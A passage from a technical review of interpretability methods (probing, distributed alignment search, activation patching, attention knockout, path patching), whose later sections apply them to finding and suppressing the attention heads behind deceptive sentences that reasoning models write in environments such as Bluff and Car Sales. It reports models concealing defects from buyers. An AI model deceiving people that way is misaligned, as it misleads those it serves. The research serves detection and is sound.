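As in the earlier example of two coin flips that must match, a linear probe performs at chance on A, on B and on both together. A non-linear probe also performs at chance on A or B alone, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely given only one sign.

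An attention-pooled probe with one head and one threshold fails too. Its pooled score is a weighted average, and the sum of the unnormalised weights is always positive. Multiplying through by that sum shows that the score exceeds a threshold t exactly when

Σ e^s(i) × (v·h(i) − t) > 0

Each term in this sum depends on one token only. Let f(a) be the term for position A, g(b) the term for position B, and c the total for all other tokens. To classify every text correctly, the probe would need

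f(+) + g(+) + c > 0 and f(−) + g(−) + c > 0

f(+) + g(−) + c ≤ 0 and f(−) + g(+) + c ≤ 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives f(+) + f(−) + g(+) + g(−) + 2c > 0. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is at most zero. These results contradict each other, so the probe must misclassify at least one of the four combinations.

It can still beat chance, because its weights can depend on b while its values depend on a. Suppose one head gives position A a score of 0 and a value of a, position B a score of −3b and a value of 0, and all other tokens very low scores. When b is −1, position B gets most of the weight, so the head's output is close to zero. A second head can do the reverse, with a score of +3b at position B and a value of −a at position A.

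| a | b | Answer | One head | Sum of two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0.05 | −0.91 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −0.95 | −0.91 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −0.05 | 0.91 |

A single head can rank at most three of the four yes–no pairs correctly here, for an AUROC of 0.75. Two heads solve the task, as does a probe with a hidden layer that reads both positions. Mean pooling also works with two thresholds, answering "yes" whenever a + b is far from zero.

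All of these successful probes can multiply two signs even if the model doesn't, just as the attention probe could compare answer options by itself. They require a control label of the same form that the model doesn't need to compute, such as whether the truth of the claim "matches" the tense of the question. If a probe predicts this label as well as it predicts the answer, it is probably doing the multiplication itself.

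### Concatenated layers

A researcher can look for a signal spread over layers by joining the last token's hidden states from several layers into one vector and training a penalised linear probe on it. The gain over a single-layer probe is often small, because each layer adds to the state below it, so neighbouring layers share most of their noise. If two layers each separate the classes by 0.5 standard deviations and their noise has a correlation of 0.9, combining them leaves the AUROC at 0.64.

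Zhang and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic templates by training linear regressions to predict δ, the model's preference for "yes" over "no", from the last token's hidden state. Layer 21 of 36 alone gave correlations of 0.955, 0.950 and 0.929 in the three versions of the parity task. Concatenating several layers gave 0.959, 0.954 and 0.936. When they trained one regression on all three versions together, concatenation gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for layer 21. An ordinary last-token probe thus missed very little of the preference in these short templates.

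The same probes transferred poorly. When they were trained on the other two versions and tested on the one with reworded prompts, the correlation fell to 0.444 for the layer 21 probe and 0.378 for the concatenated probe. Since training on all three versions worked well, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the same information in each version but along different directions. A last-token probe that fails on a new prompt format may therefore need retraining rather than activations from more layers.

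Even when concatenation helps, the signal may be in only one layer. Suppose layer 11 separates the classes by 0.5 standard deviations, layer 10 does not separate them, and the noise in the two layers has a correlation of 0.9. A joint probe can use layer 10 to subtract most of the noise in layer 11, which raises the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79. Probing each layer separately would show that layer 10 has no signal of its own.

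### Cross-layer attention probing

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* introduces CLAP, which replaces the linear probe with a small transformer. CLAP takes the hidden state from every layer at the last token of a response, compresses each to 128 numbers, and arranges them as a sequence in layer order. One or two transformer layers process this sequence together with an extra learned vector, and the output at that vector's position goes to a linear classifier. CLAP attends across layers at the last token and does not attend to earlier tokens.

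The paper compares CLAP, trained to detect false answers, with probes on the final layer and on the best single attention head. The table's non-linear probe is a small neural network that reads the same final-layer state as the linear probe. The figures are AUROCs averaged over up to three question sets.

| Model | Linear, final layer | Non-linear, final layer | Best single head | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
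| Llama 7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.812 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.780 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.735 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.681 |

The non-linear probe outperformed the linear one by only 0.003 on average, so there is little sign that the last token holds information a linear probe misses. Adding a hidden layer also cannot help a probe compare information at two positions if it reads only one of them. The control for a non-linear probe is a task with arbitrary labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

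CLAP's average gain over the linear probe was 0.013. This gain can be credited to attention across layers only if CLAP also beats a linear classifier on the concatenated layers, and on Llama 7B it did not. The classifier scored 0.831 and 0.871 on the two trivia sets, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for CLAP. When the researchers tested the same probes on questions about cities, CLAP scored 0.574 and 0.558, and the classifier scored 0.575 and 0.539. The larger difference on the city questions, 0.019, is smaller than the variation between CLAP's training runs (0.026), although the paper describes CLAP's gains on new domains as significant.

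The choice of layer explains much of CLAP's advantage over the final-layer probe. Across 20 transfers between domains, CLAP's AUROC was on average 3.9% higher than the final-layer probe's, but only 1.4% higher than that of a probe on the single layer that did best on validation data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the single-layer probe did better than CLAP.

The paper also compared signals spread over layers with signals spread over tokens. On Gemma 2B, a probe that pooled the last 20 tokens scored 0.777 on trivia, slightly above CLAP's 0.763. On the city questions, CLAP scored higher, at 0.790 against 0.723. The city result is weak evidence for preferring layers to tokens, because it comes from one transfer on one model and each method's score varied by about 0.04.

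### Sparse autoencoder features

A signal may also be spread over the thousands of numbers within one hidden state. A sparse autoencoder might turn it into a single feature, and a researcher can then train a classifier on a handful of features and check what activates each one. However, a standard autoencoder processes one position at a time, so it won't combine a signal spread over 20 tokens.

A classifier trained on autoencoder features needs to be compared with the same classifier trained on the raw activations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark of methods for locating the variables a model uses, found autoencoder features no better than the individual neurons of the hidden state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also points out that autoencoders do not decompose a model's activity uniquely, so the features leave the underlying mechanism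 undetermined. If one autoencoder yields a "commitment feature" and another trained on the same layer splits it into five, the number of features is weak evidence of how widely the model spreads the signal.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the best method for locating variables in the *MIB* benchmark. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. DAS searches for directions that change the model's output in a predicted way, whereas a probe looks for ones that predict a label. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

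The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the model might implement, with an intermediate variable such as a in the example above. The search then has four steps:

1. Take a base text and a source text, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer to the base text would be if the variable had its value from the source text.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the hidden states at the chosen location.
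3. Replace the part of the base state that lies in a small subspace with the corresponding part of the source state.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent, without changing the model, until its outputs match the algorithm's predictions.

If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new state is

h(new) = h(base) + Q Qᵀ [h(source) − h(base)]

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

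Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-neuron network that outputs "true" only if both of its input bits are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads each bit over both neurons but keeps it along one direction. The output is "true" if the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base input's first bit with the source's should produce "true". Copying only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output is "true".

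They then trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, both equal or both unequal, which is again the product of two signs. In the first layer, DAS found separate subspaces for the two equality relations with an accuracy of 1.00, while the best match to individual neurons reached 0.73. DAS accuracy fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs on the training data.

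Researchers looking for commitments could mistake the inputs to a judgment for the judgment itself, as an experiment on BERT, an early language model, shows. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But Geiger and colleagues could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words.

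DAS can also succeed by exploiting accidental structure. When Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance, accuracy rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Language models have large hidden states, so a researcher should run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights and test the result on new pairs of texts.

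This control becomes essential if the search allows nonlinear transformations instead of only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the transformation is unrestricted. They also tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a nonlinear transformation, they reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. Linear transformations came close to this only on fully trained models.

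The results on the equality task are even stronger evidence against using non-linear maps to locate a variable. Linear maps worked in the early layers and failed in the third, but non-linear maps were near-perfect in every layer, so they could not show which layer held the variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved scores on the *MIB* benchmark. Those gains may be real, but Sutter and colleagues' results mean that a high score from such a method needs the random-weights control before it can count as evidence of where the model stores a variable.

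To apply DAS across 20 positions, a researcher would join the hidden states at those positions into one vector of 81,920 numbers. A full rotation matrix for that vector has 6.7 billion entries. Geiger and colleagues restricted their BERT search to one token because of the size of the rotation matrix. The formula above requires only Q, which has 81,920 entries for each direction in the subspace. The researcher also has to choose the number of directions, though a later version of the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

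If every source text has the opposite answer to its base text and the target is always the source's answer, DAS may just find a direction that pushes the output towards "yes" or "no". Pairs with the same answer avoid this problem. In the example with a and b, suppose the base text has (+1, +1) and the source text has (−1, −1), so both answers are "yes". Swapping in only the source's a gives (−1, +1), so the answer should become "no". If the swapped subspace stores the finished answer instead of a, the output would stay "yes".

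### Features spread over attention heads

Attention heads can share a signal, as neurons can. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in an 18-layer transformer in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a replacement for an attention layer that breaks the information the layer moves into 100,000 features. Each feature has its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns, so several heads can move it together.

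When Jermyn and colleagues forced each feature to use only one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features per token to reach the same error. The features also became harder to interpret, and more of them attended between words with no apparent connection. They take this as moderate evidence that the model spreads features across heads.

To test for spread over layers, they trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of heads in layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder for both layers needed roughly half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. They see this as significant evidence that some representations cross layers, but duplication would produce the same result. If layer 10 repeated everything in layer 4, two separate autoencoders would need two active features for every one in a joint autoencoder, even though either layer alone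 carried the whole signal. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those layers had the clearest induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, so other layers may share less. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, and none of the experiments concerns a model's commitment to an answer.

A signal spread over many heads is a poor explanation for why a last-token probe fails. If 20 heads at the last position each write a weak signal along the same direction, the residual stream sums them, and a linear probe on the layer's output reads the total. Probes on single heads would miss most of the signal, so they should perform poorly while the last-token probe performs well.

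### Many predictive heads, but no decisive ones

Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in an exploratory test on Qwen3-4B, where they used linear regression to predict δ from the output of each attention head. Many heads predicted it well. The best head in each version of the task had a correlation between 0.890 and 0.969 on the training data.

They then added a vector to head outputs on new data, either along the direction the regression had found or along a random one. If a few heads controlled the preference, steering the most predictive ones should have had the largest effect.

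| Intervention | Mean shift in δ | Median shift in δ | Moved as intended | Preferred answer flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top head, regression direction | 0.026 | 0.026 | 59.7% | 0.9% |
| Random head, regression direction | 0.070 | 0.025 | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| Top head, random direction | −0.020 | −0.002 | 48.8% | 1.0% |

The direction seems to matter a little, but the choice of head does not. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism, but they infer that the information is distributed across many heads, and that how well a head predicts the preference does not measure how much that head affects it.

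The second inference is sound, but the first depends on what "distributed" means. The best single head reaches a correlation of 0.97, so at least one head carries the signal well. The results look more like redundancy, with many heads carrying nearly complete copies. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so once it contains the preference, many of them may pass it on whether or not later layers use it.

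The template is an even simpler source of copies, because any head that attends to the word "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict can predict the verdict. δ is also largest near the end, so these late states strongly influence the correlation. Repeating the screening on only the states before the model writes the total would show how many heads still predict the preference.

The intervention may also have been too weak to reveal any difference between heads. In a related experiment on the residual stream, the states were on average 2.58 from the point where the preferred answer changes. A shift of 0.07 covers less than 3% of that distance, and the random direction flipped about as many answers as the others. The strongest steering of the whole residual stream moved δ by only 0.115. All the head-level shifts are smaller than the 0.125 discrepancy that Zhang and colleagues report from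 a consistency check on their scores, although averaging over many states reduces such errors.

Another possibility is that some later heads act as backup heads and compensate for a change in an earlier head, so the preference barely moves even if the earlier head normally contributes a lot. Steering one head cannot distinguish this case from one where the head contributes nothing.

Changing more heads at once would help distinguish these explanations. If many heads each contribute a little, the effect should grow steadily as a researcher changes 1, 8 and then 64 of them. If backup heads compensate for the changed ones, the effect should stay small until the set includes the backups and then rise sharply. If the predictive heads mostly carry unused copies, changing even a large set of them should have no more effect than changing an equally large random set from the same layers.

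## Intervene to check that a location carries the commitment

The failure to steer Qwen3-4B through its most predictive heads suggests that a high probe score only identifies a candidate location. To test whether the answer depends on that location, a researcher has to change the activations there and see whether the model behaves differently.

The main interventions change different parts of the computation, so a changed answer means something different for each.

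| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a hidden state | The whole state at one position and layer | Something in that state can determine the answer |
| Attention knockout | Whether one position can attend to another in certain layers | The answer depends on information passing directly between them in those layers |
| Patching a head's output | The vector the head writes | The head matters, through where it attends, what it fetches or both |
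| Patching a head's attention pattern | Only the weights on earlier positions | Where the head attends matters |
| Path patching | One component's contribution to one later component | The effect travels along that connection |

### Replace a hidden state

Activation patching needs two texts that lead to different answers, a base and a source.

1. Run the model on the source text and save its hidden states.
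2. Run it on the base text, but replace the hidden state at layer l and position i with the one from the source.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers and positions as usual, and record its answer.
4. Repeat for each layer and position of interest.

If m is a measure of the answer, such as the log-odds of "yes" against "no", the effect of a patch is

recovery = [ m(patched) − m(base) ] / [ m(source) − m(base) ]

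For log-odds of −2 in the base run, +2 in the source run and +1 after the patch, recovery is 0.75.

In the earlier eight-token example, suppose that layer 10 computes the decision at position 3 from information at positions 1 and 2, and that a head in layer 20 copies it to position 8. Patching position 3 then flips the answer at layers 10 to 19, and patching position 8 flips it from layer 20 upwards. Patching the filler words at positions 4 to 7 doesn't change the answer. But patching positions 1 and 2 together below layer 10 also flips it, because the decision depends on them. An early position that passes this test may therefore hold the inputs to a decision that the model has not yet computed.

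Research on factual recall found a similar pair of sites. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which adds random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject and then restores the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring a state recovered the fact at an early site, the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and at a late site, the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. The late site is unsurprising because the model predicts the next word there, as in Jacopin's corrected result on rhymes.

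In a chain of thought, two runs with different commitments must differ somewhere in their text, because a model's hidden states depend only on the text so far. The cleanest pairs differ in one detail of the prompt and share everything after it. For example, two Car Sales prompts could differ only in how serious the defect is and continue with the same five sentences of reasoning. The researcher would patch positions within those shared sentences, resample the continuations and compare how often the seller conceals the defect.

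A changed answer doesn't show what information the patch transferred. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape. They chose different images and questions for the base and source runs so that each kind of information a patch could carry would produce a different letter.

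In one experiment, patching the colon just before the answer left the base answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases up to layer 20. At layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter that the base image showed in the source's panel, so the patch had transferred a pointer to a panel rather than a letter. From layer 30, the model gave the source's own letter in at least 95% of cases. The same idea would work for multiple-choice questions. If the source run lists the options in a different order from the base run, a patch that transfers the letter B leads to a different choice than one that transfers the content of the source's answer.

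### Block attention between positions

Attention knockout sets the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity, so the attention weight after the softmax is zero. Researchers usually do this in every head across a window of several layers. In 2023, Geva and colleagues used knockout to find out how information gets from the early site to the late one during factual recall. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in a band of middle and upper layers sharply reduced the probability of the correct answer.

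Khan, P and Shaik (2026) used knockout in *Deneb-Vritra* to find where a model uses information that a probe can decode almost anywhere. The model, Laya, is a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among options without generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya scores the option at a marker token placed in front of it. When Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 test items.

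Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut this to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed (90.3% to 90.0%). Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text being classified had no effect. Linear probes could decode the name from the marker states from layer 0 onward, so decoding would not have identified the layers that matter. Before running the experiment, Khan and colleagues had predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of the network.

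Attention from markers to names correlated with the knockout effect across layers (0.73) but not across heads (0.01). Removing even the most important head reduced the name-following rate by only 8.8 percentage points.

A knockout that has no effect is harder to interpret, because a second route may compensate. Gandikota and colleagues blocked attention to the image from 32 heads that retrieve the letter at the colon, and the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases. Tokens between the shape's name and the colon had also received the letter from the image. When the researchers blocked both routes, only 2.6% of the answers remained correct.

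A pathway can also be active without affecting the outcome. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on data with randomised names, and it followed the wrong name in only 11.2% of test items. When they blocked its attention to the descriptions, it followed the name in more than half. The model still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. Similarly, a model might have a pathway towards concealment that only becomes visible when a researcher blocks the pathway towards disclosure.

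Besides removing information, knockout increases a head's attention to the remaining tokens, because their weights have to sum to one. If a head normally puts 90% of its attention on the blocked token, its weight on every other token grows tenfold. Blocking other tokens that receive a similar amount of attention shows how much of the effect comes from this reweighting.

### Patch the output or the pattern

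A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its values. Replacing the whole output changes both at once, which can hide the effect of either. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. In the base run, its weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the values are 1 and −1. In the source run, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and both values are 1.

| What comes from the source | Calculation | Head output |
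|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) | 0.8 |
| Pattern only | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) | −0.8 |
| Values only | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 1.0 |
| Whole output | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.0 |

If a positive output favours "yes", patching in only the source's attention pattern reverses the head's contribution, while patching in the source's whole output hardly changes it. An output patch therefore doesn't show whether the attention pattern matters, because it can fail even when the pattern alone has an effect, and it can succeed because of the values.

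To separate the two, Gandikota and colleagues patched queries, keys and values individually. They first found 16 heads that match the requested shape to a panel. Replacing these heads' outputs moved the answer to the source's panel in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. They then searched separately for the heads whose queries or keys mattered most. Patching the source's queries into eight heads changed the answer to the panel that held the source's shape in the base image in 81.0% of cases. Patching the source's image keys into another set of eight changed it to the panel that held the base's shape in the source image in 83.1%. Replacing the values that the 16 heads read from the image left the answer unchanged in 95.4%, because those values carried only the panel's location, which was the same in both images.

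They also compared two ways of selecting the heads that retrieve the answer from the image. Patching the queries of 32 heads selected for their causal effect changed the answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for 100 heads selected in an earlier study by their attention patterns. The earlier selection included many of the right heads, but also many that were unnecessary for this task.

A more direct way to test the role of attention is to change the attention weights. Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* to test whether function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help small language models retain context. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, attention to the tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in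 Llama 3.2 1B.

The extra attention brought no consistent benefit. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement, OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse, though with only two random seeds. Adding commas at clause boundaries did help relative to inserting random content words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while the random words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through attention routing.

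The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The study confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and applying the same change to every head may help in some heads and do harm in others. The random words were also inserted at random positions, so the comma's advantage may come partly from its position. The study did not examine commitments, but it gives a reason to doubt that a shift in attention at a deceptive juncture causes the deception, even if the shift predicts the juncture well.

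### Hold a state fixed or hold the queries fixed

Patching can also run in reverse. The researcher first makes a change that alters the answer, then restores one part of the computation to its original value and checks whether the original answer returns. The meaning of the result depends on which part the researcher restores.

Gandikota and colleagues used this approach on questions with several correct letters, which the model lists separated by commas. At each comma, the model's hidden state encodes how far across the image the list is complete, a position they call the cursor. They changed which image keys the heads at the last written letter could read, which moved the cursor one panel to the right and made the model skip a letter. They then restored different parts of the computation at the comma.

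| Restored at the comma | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at layer 19 or earlier | The skip remained in 69.8% of cases |
| Hidden state at layer 23 or later | The original answer returned in 99.4% |
| Queries of the 32 heads that fetch the next letter | The original answer returned in 99.8% |

Restoring the comma's hidden state removes everything added to it up to that layer. At layer 19, this often fails to cancel the change because heads in higher layers can attend to the altered letter token again. By layer 23, the comma's state already contains the needed information, so restoring that state cancels the change. Restoring the state at successive layers therefore shows when the information reaches the comma.

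Restoring the queries leaves the moved cursor in the comma's hidden state, where a probe could presumably still detect it. The original answer returns anyway, so the cursor must affect the answer by controlling where these 32 heads attend. Holding the state fixed could not have shown this, because that removes the cursor along with all its possible effects.

The same two tests would also work for deceptive junctures. If restoring the state at the end of a sentence brings back honest continuations, the commitment passes through that state. If restoring only the queries of certain heads also brings them back, the commitment works by affecting where those heads attend, as the local-grounding account of commitment requires.

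### Trace a path into a probe's output

Researchers can also measure an intervention by its effect on a probe's output. If a last-token probe fails at layer 15 but succeeds at layer 25, path patching can identify the components between those layers that supply the signal.

For a linear probe, part of the calculation is exact. The residual stream is a running sum, so the probe's score before the sigmoid is one too:

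w·h(L, i) + b = w·h(0, i) + Σ w·o(c, i) + b

Here h(0, i) is the token's embedding and o(c, i) is the output of component c at position i, and the sum covers all components up to layer L. The direct effect of replacing one component's output with that from the source run is

direct effect = w·[ o(c, i) in source − o(c, i) in base ]

Patching the component and recomputing the layers up to L gives its total effect. If the total effect is 1.5 and the direct effect is 1.0, the other 0.5 reaches the probe through later components. (If the probe reads a normalised state, the researcher has to hold the scaling factor fixed for the sum to be exact.)

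Information from an earlier token can reach a probe at position i only through an attention head. To measure the path from position 3 through one head, the researcher gives that head the source run's keys and values at position 3, keeps all its other inputs from the base run, and multiplies the change in its output by w. If this accounts for most of the difference in the probe's score, the head supplies the signal from position 3.

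This shows how the information reaches the probe, but not whether the model uses it. The path into the probe would be just as clear if, as in the earlier case, the probe were picking up a second copy of the decision that no head reads. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the test with the model's answer as the endpoint instead of the probe.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, made a similar calculation for feedforward neurons. They gave Qwen 0.8B questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers, and found a direction in layer 13 that tracked which document the model followed (AUROC 0.994). They then multiplied the outputs of about 156 selected neurons by this direction. The summed contributions of the selected neurons in earlier layers predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with an average of 0.536 for random sets of neurons from the same layers.

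Steering along the direction also changed the choice. The share of answers based on the second document rose from 51.5% to 74.7% with positive steering and fell to 32.2% with negative steering, while steering along a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

The commitment is "hidden" in that the model does not tell the user that the documents conflict. The direction is strongest at the tokens where the model states its answer, and probes at the end of the prompt were much weaker, so the results are poor evidence that the model stored a decision long before answering.

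Attention plays a small part in the study. In a follow-up, Assefa and Cho patched individual heads and measured how much of a localised state in layer 11 each one restored. One head in that layer recovered about 0.65 of it on average over 14 pairs of prompts. They call this preliminary evidence and do not claim a complete mechanism. The score measures recovery of an internal state, not a change in the answer. The best head from a search over so few pairs will also usually do worse on new pairs.

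### Heads that suppress a deceptive sentence

Merrill and Srivastava paired the deceptive sentence at each deceptive juncture in their traces with an honest continuation of the same prefix. Throughout the deceptive sentence, they replaced the activations of selected attention heads, token by token, with those from the honest continuation.

To choose the heads, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every head from gradients instead of a separate run for each:

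estimated effect = Σ over tokens (honest activation − deceptive activation) · gradient

The gradient describes how a small change in the head's activation would alter the score, here the negative log-probability of the deceptive sentence. They ranked the heads on traces from Bluff and patched the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the probability per token had at least halved. They then tested the same set of heads on the other environments.

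The selected sets contain between 0.8% and 8.3% of a model's heads. The table gives the percentage by which each intervention reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence, averaged over the held-out environments.

| Model | Heads selected | Honest activations | Random heads, same layers | Unrelated deceptive activations | Added deceptive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 52.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 10.8 |
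| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 48.2 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 30.7 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 77.3 | 31.4 | 69.1 | 50.6 |

These figures are for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the effect on the probability of a whole sentence is much larger. For a sentence of 20 tokens, a reduction of 30.7% per token makes the sentence about 1,500 times less likely. Even the 4.7% reduction from random heads would cut the sentence's probability by more than half.

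In every model, the selected heads had a much larger effect than random heads from the same layers, so they clearly influence the deceptive sentence. It is less clear that they carry a decision to deceive. In the fifth column, the same heads received activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces, which should have had little effect if the heads carried only the choice between honesty and deception. In GPT-OSS-20B, these activations had almost as large an effect as the honest ones (69.1% and 77.3%, with standard errors of about 5 points each), and in the Llama model their effect was about two thirds as large. The evidence is better in the two Qwen models, where the unrelated activations had less than half the effect of the honest ones.

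Merrill and Srivastava point out that activations from an unrelated trace are disruptive in themselves, because they come from a different prompt and a different sentence. The control therefore changes two things at once, whereas the honest activations come from the same prefix as the deceptive sentence. A better control would use a second deceptive continuation of that prefix. If its activations suppressed the original sentence as strongly as the honest ones did, the heads would mainly carry the sentence's wording.

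The last column raises another doubt about GPT-OSS-20B. For this test, Merrill and Srivastava kept the original activations and added the average difference between deceptive and honest ones. This pushes the heads towards deception, so it should not make a deceptive sentence less likely, but in this model it halved that sentence's probability per token. The model's 128 selected heads may be sensitive to almost any disturbance.

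All these figures measure the probability of one particular sentence. A model that no longer writes "I should conceal the leak" could still write "It is better not to mention the oil" and deceive the buyer. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their patching does not measure later behaviour.

Their steering experiment comes closer. For R1-Distill Qwen-7B, they computed the average difference between honest and deceptive activations in the heads selected on Bluff. They added twice this difference to those heads during the first 50 tokens after a prefix, then let the model finish without steering. They used ten prefixes from each environment, all taken from just before a commitment and with a high rate of deception. The share of deceptive outcomes fell in every environment, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average.

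The 11-point fall is a small change in behaviour. Merrill and Srivastava regard it as a lower bound, because the model can commit to deception again once the steering stops. The fall is measured against no steering, so the direction's specific effect is how much larger the fall is than with their shuffled-direction control. Like Cox and colleagues' steering, theirs may also bias the stated decision directly without reversing an earlier commitment.

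### Does the state work in another prompt?

The patching results transferred between environments only in the sense that the same heads mattered in each. The honest activations always came from the same prefix as the sentence they replaced. Only the steering experiment took something from Bluff and used it in other environments.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why this distinction matters. He studied attention heads in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on short tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and dates. He applied four tests:

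1. Does removing the head damage the task?
2. Can a linear classifier decode the task from the head's activation?
3. After removal, does restoring the original activation in the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model carry out the original one?

One set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B passed the first test on questions about clock times. Removing these heads reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. For the leading head, restoring the activation at the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the effect.

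Quirke then moved activations from time-addition prompts into time-subtraction prompts. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but activations from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The patch had therefore carried the general context of the source prompt rather than the operation. The leading head is in layer 0, where it can read only token embeddings, so its output could contain little more than which words the prompt used.

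In eight of the representative results, restoration at the prompt tokens repaired most of the damage, but all eight failed the transfer test. The full version of that test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations.

A failed transfer is also weak evidence that the head carries nothing portable, because the test may not be sensitive enough. To check this, Quirke used a vector known to encode a task. Adding it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% in prompts that left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero in prompts with an explicit instruction to do something else, which is the kind used in the transfer test on heads. In a small model trained for the purpose, a vector overrode an explicit instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a state suitable for the test. Quirke concludes that the four kinds of evidence are separate, and does not claim that portable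 states are absent.

The transfer test is stricter than necessary for a commitment to one answer. A model may store its choice as "the second option above", which means nothing in a prompt without options, so a state that fails to transfer can still determine the answer in its own context. But anyone who claims that certain heads carry a general decision to deceive should show that activations from those heads can change the outcome in a different situation. The controls should include activations from other situations in which the model made the same choice as in the unpatched run.

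### Signs of an unreliable result

Patching can create combinations of activations that the model would never produce by itself. Incoherent text after a patch is an obvious sign of this. A less obvious sign is that patching in unrelated activations has an equally large effect. A patch can also change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive during the task. Quirke cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues that showed this for patches to a small subspace.

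The simplest check is to patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing. Khan and colleagues did this and found a difference of exactly zero. In Assefa and Cho's runs with Gemma 3 1B, code that should only have recorded activations changed the text, so they excluded those runs from their causal claims.

Backup heads cause the opposite problem by hiding a real effect. The backup can also be at a different token position, as with the two routes to the image.

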